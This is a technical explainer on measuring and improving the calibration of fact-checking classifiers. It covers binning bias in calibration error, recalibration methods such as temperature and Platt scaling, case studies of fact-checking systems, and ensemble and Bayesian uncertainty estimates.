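
The first three systems have the same calibration error, and the last two have the same AUROC. Either of the last two would work equally well for an editor who only wants to know which claims to check first. But if an editor removes posts that have more than a 90% chance of being false, the squeezed scores would never lead them to remove any.

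Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the confidence of Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model, on trivia questions. The calibration error fell to 0.013, which looks excellent, but AUROC was 0.495 and the Brier score was 0.249. Those figures fit a system that puts nearly every answer close to 50%. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch in frontier models, which ranked a set of biological hypotheses fairly well but stated poor probabilities.

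Comparing the measures can also expose errors in a results table. For one method applied to the model DeepSeek-R1, Abbasli and colleagues list a calibration error of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.307. A perfectly calibrated system's Brier score cannot exceed 0.25, the maximum of $p(1-p)$, so the two figures are very unlikely to describe the same probabilities.

### What bins hide and what they invent

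The number of bins can change the measured calibration error even when the classifier and its verdicts stay the same. Suppose a classifier gives 500 verdicts at 95% confidence, all correct, and 500 at 100% confidence, of which 95% are correct. With ten equal-width bins, all the verdicts fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 97.5%, so the error is zero. With twenty, the two groups fall in different bins, and confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in each, so the error is 0.05.

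Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out, so with unlimited data, a binned estimate of calibration error can be too low but never too high. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that for any choice of bins, there are cases where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a real image classifier on 25,000 photographs. The binned error was about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

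The choice of bins especially affects the measured calibration error of language models that write their confidence as a number, because they mostly use a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the measured error of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly stated 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moved many answers into a different bin. A difference of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two similar systems.

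Adding bins does not solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer verdicts. If a bin holds 20 verdicts at 80% confidence and 16 are right, the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 20} \approx 0.09$. A 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 58% to 92%, so the classifier's true accuracy at that confidence could plausibly be 60% or 90%. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way would take roughly 250 verdicts in that bin.

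This noise doesn't average out across bins, because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap. A bin that is too high by luck and one that is too low both add to the error. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 20 verdicts in each bin, all near 80%, the expected calibration error comes out at about 0.07 on average, nearly the same as the real 0.075 in the worked example. (There, with at least 100 verdicts in each group, chance would account for only about 0.014.)

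*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating classifiers whose true calibration was known. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, whose measured error is all noise. In another simulation, which allowed false alarms 5% of the time, fewer than 500 samples could reliably reveal only errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples. The exact thresholds depend on how the confidences are spread, but samples this large are hard to collect in fact-checking, where labels are expensive. CONFACT, the set of claims with conflicting sources, has 287 claims, and a calibration error of 0.03 measured on a set of that size would be weak evidence of either good or poor calibration.

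The usual version also covers only the winning label, so it is zero for the system in the first section that was always 80% confident but correct on 90% of its "false" verdicts and 70% of its "true" ones.

### Better estimates

A class-wise calibration error detects that last fault. For each label, the analyst compares the probabilities stated for it across all claims, including those where another label scored higher, with how often that label was correct. In the example, the stated chance of "false" is 80% for half the claims and 20% for the rest, while the observed frequencies are 90% and 30%, so the class-wise error is 0.10. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) proposed such a measure and recommended bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of bins of equal width.

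Equal-count bins help because modern classifiers give mostly high confidences. With equal-width bins, a few bins at the top therefore carry nearly all the weight, while the others are sparse or empty, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins consistently gave less biased estimates. Their own method also chooses the number of bins, adding more as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They tested which of three recalibration methods would be selected for each of ten image classifiers using the standard measure and using their new one. The standard measure agreed with their best estimate of the right choice for three classifiers, and the new one for seven.

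Equal-count bins work less well when hundreds of answers share the same stated confidence, since the analyst has to divide those answers between bins arbitrarily. If a language model uses only a few round numbers, the simplest solution is to give each number its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend this for forecasters who use only a few values, such as Finnish meteorologists who state the chance of rain in multiples of 10%.

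Another remedy subtracts the part of the gap that chance would produce. For a bin with $n_k$ verdicts, stated confidence $p_k$ and observed accuracy $o_k$, the debiased estimate that Kumar and colleagues took over from meteorology replaces the squared gap with

$$(p_k - o_k)^2 - \frac{o_k(1-o_k)}{n_k - 1}$$

Suppose the bin with 16 right verdicts out of 20 had a stated confidence of 90%. The squared gap is 0.01, the correction is $0.16/19 \approx 0.0084$, and only 0.0016 remains. Sampling noise alone would be expected to produce most of the squared gap. A single bin's corrected estimate can be negative, so the correction makes sense only for the total across bins. It also doesn't account for errors that cancel inside a bin.

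The smooth calibration error does away with bins. At each point $t$ on the scale, Błasiok and Nakkiran average the differences $y - p$ of all verdicts, with weights $K_\sigma(t, p)$ from a bell curve of width $\sigma$, so that verdicts with confidence near $t$ count most. They then add up the absolute values along the scale:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[K_\sigma(t, p)\,(y - p)\right]\right| dt$$

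A wider curve smooths more and gives a lower error. To avoid choosing the width arbitrarily, the method uses the one width $\sigma$ at which the error equals $\sigma$.

The smooth calibration error changes only slightly when the scores do. A classifier that gives every claim a 50% chance of being true has zero calibration error on a test set where half the claims are true. If its scores shift to 50.1% for the true claims and 49.9% for the false ones, the exact calibration error jumps to 0.499, because every claim given 50.1% is true and every claim given 49.9% is false. The smooth error stays small. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that if $d$ is the smallest average change to the probabilities that would make them calibrated, the smooth error lies between $d/2$ and $2\sqrt{d}$.

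Smoothed measures can also mislead. When Roelofs and colleagues tested an earlier kernel method on realistic scores, it had far more bias than any binned measure, apparently because its kernel width suited only the artificial data its inventors had used. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues that smooth diagrams can make two recalibration methods hard to compare, and recommends plotting sharpness (how informative the probabilities are) next to calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two different measures called "smooth ECE" and a third called "smooth calibration error", so a figure reported under either name without a definition is hard to interpret.

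Newer methods aim to rely on weaker assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the verdicts by confidence, multiply each difference $y - p$ by that of its neighbour, and average the products. If the classifier is calibrated, positive and negative products balance. If it is overconfident by 10 points throughout, each difference averages $-0.10$ and the products average 0.01, the squared error. This method requires no choice of bins or widths, and on average its estimate never exceeds the true squared error. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a recalibration function and uses it to estimate the error. To estimate the average absolute gap, the function only has to be right about whether each confidence is too high or too low, which is easier than getting the size of the error right.

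Every method of measuring calibration requires assumptions. If confidences have many decimal places, no value occurs twice, and one correct verdict at 83.12% cannot show whether verdicts at that confidence are correct 83% of the time or always. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that for any estimator there are cases in which it is badly wrong on average, however large the sample. The solution is to assume that accuracy changes gradually with confidence, which is plausible for most classifiers, but the test does not establish it.

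A bootstrap interval shows how much any calibration measure might vary with another sample. The analyst draws verdicts from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one, recalculates the measure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Related verdicts should be drawn together. Igoe and colleagues resample whole episodes, and a rumour test should resample whole rumours, since 1,000 posts about 50 rumours contain much less information than 1,000 separate claims. A bootstrap can't remove bias, so an interval around the ordinary binned error may be narrow but too high.

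### What a sound report contains

A buyer or editor comparing veracity classifiers should first expect a proper score for each one, alongside the score of a constant forecast on the same claims, because a score such as 0.16 means little without that baseline. The evaluation should also include a calibration measure with its uncertainty interval and exact definition, including the number and type of any bins, and a reliability diagram that shows how many verdicts each point represents. It should include AUROC or another discrimination measure to show whether the scores are useful for setting priorities. If a system can abstain, the evaluation should also give its error rate at each answer rate. It should state whose ratings served as labels and when the claims circulated.

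These measures should be reported separately for each label, topic and language, because overconfidence in one language can cancel out underconfidence in another when the results are combined, just as errors cancel within a bin. However, small groups make the estimates less precise. If a test set of 2,000 claims is spread evenly over five languages and four topics, each combination has only 100 claims, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Dividing those 100 claims into bins would mostly measure noise. It is better to compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, which requires no bins, and to report the number of claims beside the result.

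## How can raw scores be turned into calibrated probabilities?

Suppose an evaluation shows that verdicts given at 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time. Recalibration can correct this without retraining the classifier. It fits a function, or map, that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities, which users see instead of the scores.

The developer fits the map on labelled claims that were not used to train the classifier. A network can get nearly all of its training claims right, so a map fitted on those would put almost every verdict near 100%. Developers usually divide the labelled claims into a training set, a calibration set and a test set. They train the classifier on the training set, fit the map to its scores on the calibration set, then freeze both and measure calibration on the test set. The separate test set is needed because a flexible map could fit chance patterns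 in the calibration set and look better there than it is. All posts about one rumour belong in the same set, since otherwise the classifier would be tested on rumours it was trained on.

### Maps for one score

The 64% for the bridge rumour came from the simplest map, histogram binning. The developer sorts the calibration set into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's claims that proved false. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distorted, but each bin needs enough claims for a reliable estimate. If it takes about 250 claims to estimate one bin's frequency to within 5 percentage points, ten bins need about 2,500, and more if the scores are concentrated in a few bins. The probability can also change abruptly between bins, so scores of 0.799 and 0.801 can produce quite different probabilities.

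Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The algorithm goes through the calibration set in order of score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls. Suppose four groups of 20 claims, from lowest to highest score, contain 10, 14, 12 and 18 false ones, or 50%, 70%, 60% and 90%. The drop from 70% to 60% violates the assumption, so the algorithm pools those two groups at 65%. The number and width of the steps in the resulting map from scores to probabilities therefore depend on the data. The map is least reliable at the ends of the scale. If the five highest-scoring claims in the calibration set all proved false, it assigns every later claim with a score that high a 100% chance of being false, and a single true claim among them makes the log loss infinite.

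Platt scaling assumes a particular shape instead. Platt (1999) devised it for support vector machines, classifiers that return a signed score with no fixed limits. If $z$ is the score for "false", the calibrated probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az+b)}}$$

The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the scores, and the offset $b$ shifts them all towards one label. Because the method fits only two numbers, it can work with far fewer claims than histogram binning, but it is accurate only if the log-odds that a claim is false rise linearly with the score.

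The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on the calibration set. Platt softened the labels for this step to stop the slope from growing without limit if the scores separate the two groups perfectly. With 20 false claims and 30 true ones, the targets are 21/22 for false claims and 1/32 for true ones, instead of 1 and 0. In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng (2007) proved that the fitting problem has no false minima where a search could get stuck. They also found a bug in Platt's published pseudocode. Even after they fixed it, the procedure sometimes returned a poor fit and, on one dataset, caused an average of 589 numerical overflows per problem, while their replacement caused none.

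The right shape depends on the classifier. Naive Bayes, a text classification method, treats each feature as independent evidence, so it counts overlapping evidence more than once and pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Random forests, which average many decision trees, push probabilities away from 0 and 1. In an example from *Probability calibration*, a guide for the scikit-learn software library, their probabilities cluster around 0.2 and 0.9 and are rarely close to 0 or 1. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared about ten learning methods and found that neural networks were already well calibrated, but that boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after recalibration. Good calibration before any adjustment is therefore a weak reason to prefer one classifier to another.

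Beta calibration is a compromise for classifiers that already return a probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a \ln p - b \ln(1-p) + c$$

If $a = b$, this is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds. Letting $a$ and $b$ differ allows a stronger correction at one end of the scale, which helps if a classifier is overconfident when it labels claims false but not when it labels them true.

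### One temperature for every label

With three or more labels, the map has to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. Temperature scaling does this by dividing every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the logits for a claim are 4 for "false", 1 for "true" and 0 for "unverified". At $T = 1$, the logits are unchanged and "false" gets a probability of 0.936. At $T = 2$, it gets 0.736. The verdict is still "false", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest.

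Suppose a developer wants to find $T$ and the calibration set has 1,000 claims with these logits. Of those claims, 736 are false, 164 are true and 100 are unverified.

| Temperature | "false" | "true" | "unverified" | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.752 |
| 3 | 0.613 | 0.225 | 0.162 | 0.787 |

The loss is lowest at $T = 2$, where the average logit of the correct label ($4 \times 0.736 + 1 \times 0.164 = 3.11$) equals the average that the probabilities imply. At $T = 1$ they imply 3.79, so the classifier is overconfident. The two averages also match at the best temperature for a real calibration set, where the logits differ from claim to claim. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that the loss is convex in $1/T$, so any standard search will find the best value. They also trace the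 idea to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used the same one-number adjustment in 1958 to test whether the probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome were calibrated.

The method fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, because the loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which pushes every confidence toward 100%. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has an 8% chance of making no mistakes on a set of 50 claims. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at 1 or above, so that recalibration can never raise confidence.

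Small calibration sets make recalibration unreliable even when they contain mistakes. If the example used 100 claims instead of 1,000, sampling error alone could leave the top label's recalibrated probability anywhere from about 64% to 81%. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports a test in which temperature scaling, with only 1% of the data set aside, raised the individual networks' average calibration error from 0.040 to 0.111.

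### Errors that differ by label or topic

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every claim, so it cannot correct overconfidence on some claims and underconfidence on others. For example, the earlier system was always 80% confident, but it was right about 90% of the time when it answered "false" and 70% of the time when it answered "true". Its average accuracy already equals its confidence, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves its scores unchanged.

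Platt scaling can repair this system because it includes an offset, $b$. Temperature scaling with two labels is Platt scaling with $b = 0$ (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). A slope of 1.10 and an offset of 0.68 turn an 80% chance of "false" into 90% and a 20% chance into 30%, which are the observed frequencies. But the same map can change some verdicts. It would turn a 40% chance of "false" into 56%, so a claim that the classifier had called true would now count as false.

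The offset doesn't help if the errors depend on the topic. Suppose a two-label classifier gives 90% confidence to 500 health claims and 500 political ones, and is right about 80% of the health claims and 96% of the political ones. The best temperature lowers the confidence to 88% for both, which is 8 points too high for health and 8 too low for politics. Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression have the same limitation, because two claims with the same score always get the same probability. The developer can fit a separate map for each topic if each has enough labelled claims.

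With several labels, the counterpart of Platt scaling is matrix scaling, which replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$ before the softmax. Each new logit can then depend on all the old ones. Vector scaling allows only a separate multiplier and offset for each label. Dirichlet calibration has the same form as matrix scaling but starts from the logarithms of the class probabilities $p$:

$$q = \text{softmax}(W \ln p + b)$$

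A full matrix and its offsets contain 12 numbers for three labels and 10,100 for 100 labels. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear map of this kind that never changes a verdict, and they recommend it for very accurate classifiers. Their recommendation is less applicable to a fact-checking system that often confuses "refuted" with "not enough information", because changing some of its verdicts may well improve it.

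### The 2017 comparison and what came after

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* made temperature scaling the standard choice. The paper tested the main calibration methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset. The table gives the expected calibration error, in per cent, for five of them.

| Task | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
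| Images, 100 classes | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| Birds, 200 species | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 | 4.34 | 5.22 |
| News articles, 20 topics | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
| Film reviews, 5 grades | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.09 | 1.65 |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

Matrix scaling made the image classifier worse because it had to fit 10,100 numbers to 5,000 images. Vector scaling can use a different multiplier for each class, but the multipliers it learned were nearly identical. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* concludes from this that the networks' miscalibration was simple enough to correct with one number.

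That conclusion fits the image classifiers better than the text classifiers. On the news articles and film reviews, temperature scaling left more error, and another method did better. The case against matrix scaling is also weak for a fact-checker with three labels, and Mattei and Loureiro cite later studies in which carefully restrained versions could compete with temperature scaling. There is also little reason to expect one multiplier to suit all three labels, because "not enough information" is a different kind of label from "supported" and "refuted".

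The networks in the comparison are now old, and some later image models turned out to be well calibrated without any correction. Mattei and Loureiro, citing Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), write that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning damage this calibration. Language models can also be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. *BALAR* (2026) describes a system that asks questions before it answers, and reports temperatures fitted for several language models on two tasks. Every temperature was above 1 on the medical task iCraft-MD, which indicates overconfidence, and below 1 on AR-DC, a set of detective cases, which indicates underconfidence. Using a temperature fitted on one task could therefore make calibration worse on another.

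A fitted map usually keeps working on new cases of the same kind. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted maps on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. For an image classifier, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error on the test half from 0.262 to 0.030. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering MMLU questions, Platt scaling reduced it only from 0.183 to 0.090. The error on the half used for fitting was almost the same, at 0.091, so the map had not overfitted. The remaining error probably arose because a two-parameter curve could not describe how the scores were distorted.

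### Three systems from fact-checking

*A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2023) presents E-BART, a network that compares a claim with evidence, labels it and writes a short explanation. Soprano, a co-author, reports that the team fitted a temperature on the first 9,999 examples of the development set of e-FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, and tested it on the rest. The expected calibration error fell from 11.44% to 1.61%, and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any of the ten bins fell from 26.35 points to 6.92.

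Two of Soprano's examples show how this changed the confidence of individual verdicts. E-BART correctly labelled a claim about an Indian soap opera "supported", and its confidence fell from 98.7% to 85.1%. It wrongly gave the same label to the claim that Henry III took the throne at the age of two, and its confidence fell from 55.0% to 43.2%. Together, these changes imply a temperature of roughly 2.1 to 2.5. The second verdict is still wrong, but readers can now see that the system's confidence in it is below 50%.

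This is a clean demonstration, but the data suit the method because the claims used for fitting and testing came from the same collection. The evaluation doesn't include separate results for the three labels or an interval for the 1.61%. Some of the labels are also doubtful, and scores calibrated to them will reflect their mistakes. One claim is that the film *Marnie* was directed by "The Master of Nothing", but according to the evidence, its director was Alfred Hitchcock, known as "The Master of Suspense". The official label is "not enough information", while E-BART predicted "refuted", which Soprano considers correct.

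*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) combines several signals instead of rescaling one score. The system retrieves passages from Wikipedia, has a language model write 16 candidate verdicts, and scores them with a second model that checks whether the passages support the claim. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the chosen verdict is correct. Its inputs include the average probability of the generated words, the second model's score, the share of candidates that agree, and the length of the explanation. Dixit and Pandey fitted the regression on 10,000 examples from VitaminC, which pairs claims with slightly different versions of Wikipedia sentences, and tested the system on VitaminC and FEVER, the collection behind e-FEVER.

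On FEVER, adding the calibrator reduced the expected calibration error from 0.0312 to 0.0125 and the Brier score from 0.161 to 0.083. Accuracy also rose, from 77.5% to 84.7%, because the calibrator helps decide the verdict and changes it to "uncertain" when confidence is below 60%. Calibration affects the Brier score through the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, whose average cannot exceed the expected calibration error, so better calibration explains at most 0.03 of the 0.08 improvement. The rest must come from more accurate verdicts and better separation of right verdicts from wrong ones. These gains benefit users, but they make the comparison a poor measure of what recalibration alone achieved.

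The VitaminC results are less trustworthy. Dixit and Pandey trained the language model on all parts of VitaminC, so it had already seen the examples used to fit the calibrator and test the system. This probably helps explain the 99.78% accuracy. The reported figures also conflict. With that accuracy and a calibration error of 0.0077, the Brier score for confidence in the verdict could be no higher than about 0.012, but the paper gives 0.073. The FEVER test avoids the training overlap, but FEVER claims also come from Wikipedia and are weak evidence about rumours on social media.

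Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, tackled an earlier step, which is to pick out the statements that deserve a fact-check at all. They wanted a cheap model that could do this for a commercial service. For each new statement, their method finds the $k$ most similar labelled statements and adds the model's average error on them to its score $c$:

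$$\theta = c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(Y_j - c_j)$$

Here $Y_j$ is 1 if neighbour $j$ was worth checking and 0 otherwise, and $c_j$ is the model's score for it. Because the correction is local, it can raise scores on one topic and lower them on another, which a single temperature cannot do. One test used statements from the 2016 US presidential debates, with neighbours drawn from 1,314 labelled statements from 2012. Before correction, the small model Gemma 3 4B marked 66% of the 2016 statements as worth checking, when only 26.5% were. Correcting with ten neighbours raised its weighted F1 (a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1) from 0.568 to 0.760. The much larger Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 0.832 to 0.858.

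The neighbours' labels alone account for much of the gain. The formula is equivalent to taking the share of neighbours that were worth checking and adding the difference between the model's score for the new statement and its average score for the neighbours. A model that gives everything the same score therefore contributes nothing. The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, contributes little. It scored 0.114 on its own and 0.721 after the correction, but averaging the neighbours' labels without the model scored 0.703.

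Despite the title, the study doesn't show that the corrected scores are calibrated probabilities. It reports no calibration error, and some scores fall outside 0 to 1, such as −0.33 for "I have no loans from Russia". The nominal 95% intervals succeeded only 47% to 69% of the time. Amatya and colleagues leave a comparison with Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression to future work. The results support the method as a way to improve decisions with few resources, but a developer who wanted probabilities would still have to recalibrate its output.

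### What recalibration cannot do

Only rescaling scores doesn't improve discrimination. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps all claims in the same order, and isotonic regression changes the order only by creating ties. Hao and colleagues say the same of temperature scaling, but with three labels it can change the order of some claims. For example, a claim with logits of 4, 1 and −5 gets 95.2% confidence at $T = 1$, just below the 95.7% for a claim with logits of 3.8, 0 and 0. At $T = 2$, the first claim has the higher confidence, 81% compared with 77%. Such swaps are a side effect of the formula, and there is no general reason to expect them to improve the ranking.

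*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) shows that a system's calibration error can fall sharply while its confidence scores become little better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On one set of questions, a question-answering system was right 33% of the time. Temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 27.1% to 4.0%, but cut another measure, MacroCE, only from 43.6% to 42.5%. MacroCE averages the shortfall from full confidence on right answers and the confidence on wrong ones, giving both groups equal weight. A system that gives every answer the same confidence always scores 50%, whatever that confidence is, so MacroCE is a poor test of calibration. However, the recalibrated system's score was close enough to 50% to show that its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

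R2VC and the check-worthiness method can improve the ranking because they use information beyond the original score, such as agreement between candidates or the labels of similar statements. But R2VC cannot correct for facts that none of its inputs reflect. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 of its errors and found that confidence was highest where retrieval had failed, most often because the system had found a page about the wrong person or thing. The passages looked relevant and the second model found a clear answer in them, so nothing in the calibrator's inputs indicated an error.

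Finally, every map needs to be fitted on labelled claims that resemble the ones it will be applied to. Fact-checkers' archives are convenient, but fact-checkers choose claims that are prominent and possible to check, while a platform's classifier also has to judge obscure and vague ones. Archives also differ from each other. A map fitted on Snopes articles would probably overstate the chance of a favourable rating at PolitiFact, where such ratings are much rarer. A developer can reduce this problem by paying people to label a random sample of the posts the classifier receives.

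## How can a classifier show that it does not know?

If two rumours both score 0.82, a recalibration map gives them the same adjusted score, even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none. The original score isn't reliably lower for unfamiliar items either. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) point out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that people often misread the softmax output as the model's confidence, although a network can give a label a probability near 1 for an input far from all its training data.

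The usual remedy is to compare several models. Suppose five networks, trained on the same claims from different random starting points, judge two rumours. They give probabilities of "false" of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84 for the first rumour, and 0.55, 0.61, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for the second. Both sets average 0.82, but the second is more spread out. Where the training data determine the answer, networks that fit those data equally well should give similar probabilities. Elsewhere, their probabilities can differ. The spread therefore estimates model uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that more training data could remove.

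### Three ways to get several models

The ideal version comes from Bayesian statistics. Training normally produces one setting $\theta$ of the network's weights. A Bayesian network instead has a probability distribution over settings, given the training data $D$, and averages the predictions of all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

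Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Practical methods differ mainly in how they choose the $M$ plausible settings on the right-hand side.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by getting many predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off random units in the network at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same item through the network many times with different units missing, and use the average output as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. They proved that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is equivalent to an approximation of a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process.

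In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits was shown a 1 rotated step by step. At intermediate angles, it classified the image as a 5. A single pass through the network could give that label a very high probability, but over 100 passes the probabilities ranged from almost 0 to almost 1. A system that measured this spread could send the image to a person.

The method needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout, and 10 passes can give a reasonable estimate. The passes can run in parallel if there is enough memory, but otherwise the method is much slower. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) reports that 50 passes often made its image network 50 times slower, which would turn 150 milliseconds per image into 7.5 seconds. The slowdown is much smaller for networks with dropout only in the last few layers, because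 only those layers have to run again.

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. The method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) is to train five networks with a proper scoring rule such as log loss, each with different random starting weights and a different shuffle of the data, and average their probabilities. An optional step adds slightly altered copies of the training items, chosen to be harder. Each network trains on all the data. Giving each one a random sample drawn with replacement, as statisticians often do, made the results worse, and such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

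On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Log loss fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and 0.789, so five networks gave nearly 90% of the improvement that ten did on both measures. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, for which no answer could be right. Monte Carlo dropout still gave some letters high confidence, while the ensemble's probabilities were much more spread out. An ensemble of five needs five times the training, storage and computation of a single network, although a developer can afterwards train one smaller network to imitate it.

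The Laplace approximation is an alternative that needs less computation because it starts from a single trained network. Near the trained weights, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped. The data determine a combination of weights precisely if the bowl is steep in that direction, but many values fit almost equally well if it is flat. The method approximates the distribution over weights with a bell curve centred on the trained values, using the inverse of the loss's curvature as the covariance. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, date the mathematics to the 18th century and find the method competitive with ensembles and dropout while using much less computation.

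The curvature matrix has one row and one column for each weight, so for a network with 100 million weights it would have $10^{16}$ entries. A common solution is to treat only the last layer as uncertain. With 768 features and three labels, that layer has 2,307 weights and offsets. Its matrix has about 5.3 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

For two labels, the result is a simple correction. If the logit for "false" has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the averaged probability is approximately

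$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\mu}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}$$

With a mean logit of 3 and no variance, the probability is 95%. With the same mean, a familiar claim with a variance of 0.5 gets 94%, and an unfamiliar one with a variance of 20 gets 73%. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction differs from claim to claim. But the earlier layers stay fixed, so if they turn an unfamiliar rumour into the same features as a familiar one, the last layer cannot tell them apart.

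Monte Carlo dropout in particular has done poorly in later tests. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already questioned its Bayesian interpretation for cases where the developer fixes the dropout rate in advance, since a real Bayesian estimate has to depend on the data. Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that neither Monte Carlo dropout nor standard Bayesian networks gave high uncertainty on data unlike the training set, while Gaussian processes always did. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared it with Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks in controlled experiments and found its estimates unreliable. Monte Carlo dropout remains popular because it is easy to add to an existing classifier.

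### Dividing the doubt in two

A spread of probabilities can also show what kind of doubt lies behind an average. The standard method uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a list of probabilities is, in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and, for two labels, reaches 1 at 50–50. If $\bar p$ is the average of the members' probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, then

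$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which member was right.

Suppose every member of the ensemble gives a rumour a 0.5 chance of being false. The total uncertainty and the average entropy of the members are both 1 bit, so the formula classes all the uncertainty as data uncertainty. Now suppose half the members give 0.99 and half give 0.01. The average prediction is still 0.5 and the total uncertainty still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits are model uncertainty. In the first case, the evidence may be mixed, in which case more training would not help. In the second, each member has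 a definite answer, and labelled examples of similar rumours could show which members to trust.

The same formula distinguishes between the two anonymous accounts in the earlier newsroom example, which both had a 50% chance of being right. The little-known account, described by Beta(2,2), has 0.16 bits of model uncertainty, while the well-known one, described by Beta(200,200), has 0.002 bits.

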